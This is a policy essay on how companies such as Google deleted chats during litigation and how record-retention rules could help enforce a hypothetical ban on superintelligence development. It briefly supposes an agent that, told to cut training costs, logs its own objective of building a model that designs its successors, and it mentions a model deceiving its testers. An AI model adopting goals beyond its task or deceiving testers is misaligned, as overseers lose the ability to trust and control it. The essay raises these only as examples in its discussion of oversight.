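In September 2008 Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, asked employees to "think twice before you write about hot topics". He also announced that the company's chat program would default to "off the record" to avoid "inadvertent retention" of messages, according to Edelman (2025), *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*. Edelman is a longtime critic of Google and relies heavily on its opponents' court filings, but he quotes many of the original documents.

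The Justice Department described how Google stored employees' chats in February 2023, when it asked for sanctions in its case about the company's search monopoly. Google generally kept chats with "history on" for 30 days to 18 months, and chats with "history off" for only 24 hours. Employees controlled the setting, even when they were under a legal hold (an instruction to stop deleting records because of a lawsuit or investigation). They had to notice when a chat became relevant and turn the history on themselves. In a training course called "Communicate with Care", Google taught employees that an off-the-record chat was better than an email on a sensitive subject because the company would not retain the chat.

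Many employees acted on the suggestion. 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* draws on a list that government lawyers filed, in which staff asked one another to turn chat history off. Chief executive Sundar Pichai made the same request in a group chat. In another chat, an employee said a plan could lead to lawsuits, then noticed that history was on, swore and stopped.

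Most of these requests probably survive because chat history was still on when employees made them. Several are the last lines of their chats. The requests are good evidence that employees moved conversations to avoid discovery, but they do not show what the employees said next.

A company can reasonably advise employees to write carefully so that readers don't misunderstand its documents, as they badly misunderstood Ford's memo on burn deaths. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court observed that businesses commonly design retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. Google got into trouble because it kept deleting chats when it had reason to expect lawsuits. The Justice Department said Google did so throughout the search investigation and for more than two years after the government sued, until 8 February 2023.

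Google's opponents have tried to measure the loss. In an advertising case led by Texas, the plaintiffs' expert examined a log of Google chats and calculated that the company had failed to keep at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87 percent, according to Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. The figure for Pichai was above 96 percent. In the federal government's own advertising case, the plaintiffs reported that the chats of at least two witnesses increased eightfold once Google stopped deleting them automatically. One would expect that increase if seven in eight of the witnesses' earlier messages had been deleted, which is close to the expert's figure. But the plaintiffs may have picked those two witnesses because their increases were large, and how much people chat may vary from year to year. Google responded in the federal case that its opponents had not shown that it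 had lost any relevant messages.

Google's employees also hid records by misusing privilege. Pichai testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged only to indicate that they were confidential. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* reports that Google gave up its privilege claims for 26 documents in a random sample of 210. False claims of privilege do less lasting damage than deletion, because a judge can still order the company to produce the documents.

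### When a company must stop deleting

A company must preserve evidence for a lawsuit once it reasonably expects one, which may be long before anybody files a complaint. A subpoena or a threatening letter is usually enough to trigger this duty. A company that plans to sue must preserve its own records while it is still planning. Texas sent Google a civil investigative demand in September 2019, but the plaintiffs say that until 2022 Google had no legal hold on 61 of the 202 employees whose files mattered.

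This timing would make a ban on superintelligence harder to enforce. The developer behind Larch could have its chats deleted every night throughout 2027. By the time the regulator's demand arrived in June 2028, most of the discussion about whether to continue the project after the ban might have been lawfully deleted. The developer would have broken its duty only if it already expected an investigation or lawsuit. Any work-product claims it made over papers from 2027 might help prove that it did, since they would imply that it was already preparing for litigation.

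Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may respond to the loss of electronic records only after finding that a party should have preserved them for litigation, that it lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the deletion.

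A judge may go further only after finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. Even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour. An enforcer who wants to use such a presumption to help prove a project's purpose would therefore first have to prove that the developer intended to deprive it of the records. Google argued that its opponents had to prove this intent to an especially high standard, and American judges disagree about whether that is right.

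### How three judges responded to Google

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato took evidence about the chats and found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant messages. He told jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, though nobody can tell how much the missing messages contributed to the verdict. In a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), Donato wrote that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence" that employees, including the chief executive, had misused privilege to keep communications secret.

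In the search case, Google argued that its precautions were reasonable and that the government had complained too late. The Justice Department's *The United States’ Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) countered that Google had not disclosed its deletion policy until January 2023. Judge Amit Mehta could not at first decide whether Google had meant to deprive the government of the chats, so he asked for Google's legal holds and sworn statements from 20 employees. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken antitrust law, but he imposed no sanctions for the deletion because they would not have changed his view of its liability. He warned that Google might not be so lucky next time. He was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, and was not surprised that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages seen in earlier cases, such as Microsoft's.

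Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's advertising case, was equally critical. Legal Dive reports that she called Google's legal hold policies "absolutely inappropriate and improper" before the trial. At a hearing in August 2024 she described Walker's memo as an "incredible smoking gun". She also pointed out that if Google had kept chats by default, a single deletion would have stood out and the government could have asked why it was made. Nobody could do that because Google deleted everything that employees did not choose to save. In April 2025 she found that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets. She wrote that its handling of evidence "may well be sanctionable", but did not impose a penalty because she had enough other evidence to rule against it.

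The argument has continued in New York, where advertisers and publishers are also suing Google. Koenig (2025) reported in *Foes Urge Court To Assume Google Hid Evidence* that they wanted the court to presume that deleting the chats had concealed important evidence. In August 2026 Google was still opposing the publishers' requests for more information about its policies, according to Law360's *Google Says Publishers Can't Get 'Fake Privilege' Discovery*.

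The judges in the search and advertising cases could rule against Google without relying on the missing chats. Mehta did not have to decide whether Google had deleted them on purpose, because the antitrust claims before him did not require proof of intent. A judge enforcing a purpose-based ban might have much less other evidence, and the lost messages would probably have been about the purpose the judge had to determine.

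### Why a presumption is weaker than the messages

Presuming that lost messages were unfavourable does not reveal what they said. Suppose Larch's leader had written, "Move the self-improvement code to Larch on 3 January and keep the old targets." With that message, an investigator would know which code to read and which targets to ask about. Without it, a juror has to guess what the team was hiding, which might have been a superintelligence project, pirated training data or a safety incident. Some of the deleted messages may have helped the developer, for instance by showing that an executive had rejected the old targets.

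The presumption would be even weaker in a criminal trial. Prosecutors could argue, and jurors could accept, that a founder deleted her messages because she knew she was guilty. But Rule 37(e) applies only to civil cases, and under *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) a judge may not tell jurors that they must presume criminal intent.

### Disappearing messages at AI companies

On 2 February 2026 OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence in the suit that Musk's companies had brought against OpenAI and Apple. OpenAI alleged that xAI had told employees to use tools that automatically delete messages, even while xAI was planning to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). OpenAI also said that Musk's companies had produced no emails, texts, or messages from Signal or X's own service, XChat. It asked the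 court to stop their staff from using disappearing messages and to appoint a "neutral forensic inspector", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*.

The accusation would be serious if true, because a company planning to sue knows before anyone else that it must preserve its records. But it comes from an opponent, and OpenAI's explanation, disappearing chats, would not account for missing emails, which normally stay on a server until somebody deletes them. Musk's companies may have been slow or unwilling to hand the emails over. An AI company might also use disappearing messages to protect its secrets from hackers. Judging xAI's intent would require knowing when it gave the instruction, when it first considered suing, and whether it exempted employees likely to have evidence.

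Lawyers also have tactical reasons to accuse an opponent of destroying evidence. Heise's *Court proceedings* suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to speed up the case. In August 2026 a California judge rejected Meta's accusation that state attorneys general had failed to preserve evidence. Meta had asked the judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying, which the judge called a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

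An investigator who suspected that a developer had become more secretive after the *Musk v. Altman* disclosures could test this without reading any deleted messages. The developer's retention settings, training slides and monthly message counts for each channel would show whether and when staff moved from email to disappearing chats. A sudden move in January 2026, when the court quoted Brockman's notes, would suggest that the publicity had influenced them. It would be weak evidence that the developer was pursuing superintelligence, because cautious lawyers would advise the same move at a company that made only coding tools.

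### Records that AI systems write

AI systems can create records where people would have left none. They may now transcribe a meeting in full, and an AI agent that works on a problem for several days may log every step. These records could partly make up for people's growing caution about what they put in writing, but they also make it harder to tell whose purpose a sentence expresses.

Suppose a researcher says in a meeting, "If we wanted superintelligence, we would fund this first." The meeting software summarizes this as "The team agreed to fund superintelligence research first" and emails the summary to twelve people, none of whom corrects it. A lawyer might argue that the company adopted the statement by not correcting it, but silence is weak evidence of agreement when few people may have opened the summary. If the company had kept a recording of the meeting, it would show what the researcher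 said.

Drafts written by AI models raise a similar problem. Suppose an executive asks a model for an ambitious strategy paper, and the model writes, "Our goal is superintelligence by 2029." If she sends the paper to the board and the board funds it, the goal is the company's, even though a model wrote the sentence. If she never sends it, the draft mainly shows how the model responded to a request for ambition. An investigator therefore needs her request, her edits and any approval as well as the draft.

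Agents' logs can be even more ambiguous. An engineer might tell an agent to make training cheaper and later find that it has logged the objective "build a model that can design its successors". The agent could have devised this as a step towards cheaper training, copied it from a document, or restated somebody else's instruction. The standing instructions in the model demand would help an investigator find out which. If a manager read the log and let the work continue, then from that point the company at least knew what the agent was doing.

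The logs are much better evidence of conduct. They can show which experiments ran, when, and on how many chips.

The volume of agents' logs makes a single damning line almost worthless as evidence. If 10,000 agents each wrote 1,000 log entries a day, a company would accumulate 10 million entries a day. Even a company without the aim would produce about 200 damning lines in that time, at the rate of one in 50,000 assumed earlier. Investigators would have to look at what people told the agents to do and what those people approved.

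Developers could also use AI to word their records more cautiously. A writing assistant could flag a sentence such as "this gets us to superintelligence" before an employee sends it and suggest "this supports our research objectives". An investigator would learn very little from the final email. The assistant's logs might preserve the original sentence, but only if the company kept them.

### Making developers keep better records

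Lawmakers could require developers to keep certain records for a fixed period, whether or not they expect a lawsuit. American brokerage firms already have to keep their business communications for at least three years. Since 2021 regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for letting staff discuss business on WhatsApp and other channels where the firms did not preserve the messages. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to prove only that the firm should have kept a missing record, not why it is missing.

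A ban could require large developers to keep roadmaps, chip requests and board papers for ten years, and to keep for three years the work messages of the people who approve them. Such rules would meet resistance. When the government proposed retention duties for Google after winning the search case, Google (2025) called them "unnecessary and overbroad".

A law could also require developers to write minutes for major training decisions. One page might be enough to record the abilities the developer wanted, its reasons, the options it rejected, any objections and the name of the person who approved the run. A developer hiding its aim would write something harmless, such as "to improve our coding product", but the page would still commit a named person to an explanation that investigators could compare with the chip logs and the model's test results. If there were no minutes, a civil court could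 presume that the run was aimed at superintelligence unless the developer proved otherwise. The draft treaty makes a similar assumption about illegal training runs. A presumption based on missing minutes would help an enforcer more than the one in Rule 37(e), because the law would specify what the court should presume.

Federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, but prosecutors must prove intent. Lawmakers could add civil fines for missing records without requiring that proof. The fines should rise with the developer's spending on computing. Otherwise, a company with billions at stake might find it cheaper to delete the records and pay.

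Regular inspections would leave developers less time to delete records. In the search case, the *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia provides for a five-member technical committee that can interview Google's staff, copy any document they hold and examine its source code. The committee must report to the government and the states every three months for the first three years. A similar committee at an AI developer could ask about a training run while people still remembered why they had approved it. Developers would still need to write minutes, because the committee could not inspect records that nobody had made.

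The main expense of keeping and disclosing messages would be paying lawyers to review them before handing them over. Narrow demands can limit that expense, and small companies could be exempt. Storage would cost far less. The plaintiffs in the Texas case estimated that each relevant Google employee sent and received about 20,000 chat messages a year. At that rate, 5,000 employees would accumulate 100 million messages a year, or roughly 100 gigabytes at a kilobyte each, which fits on a memory stick.

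Privacy is a stronger objection, because people discuss illnesses and complain about their managers in work chats, and thieves could steal whatever a company stores. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI protested that this broke its privacy commitments to users, and the duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. A law to preserve evidence of developers' aims could leave out customers' conversations and cover only the work accounts of people who make major decisions. It could also require companies to delete the messages when the retention period ends.

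The most serious objection is that retention could discourage frank debate about safety. A researcher who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers should tell her colleagues promptly and plainly. If she expects a prosecutor to quote her, she may phone just one of them, and the others may never hear about the problem. Google's employees showed how readily people move sensitive conversations when they fear being quoted in court.

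American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and regulators generally do not use the reports to punish them. A similar rule could protect an AI researcher from punishment for what she reveals in a safety report. Extending that protection to her employer would be a mistake, because the report might be the best evidence that executives knew about a danger and carried on. It would also give managers a reason to label roadmaps as safety documents, much as Google's staff labelled ordinary emails as privileged.

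Protecting only the researcher would not remove her fear of harming the company, so some frank conversations would still happen by phone or in person rather than in writing. Retention rules should therefore focus on decisions about money, staff and chips, which a large company can hardly carry out without written instructions.
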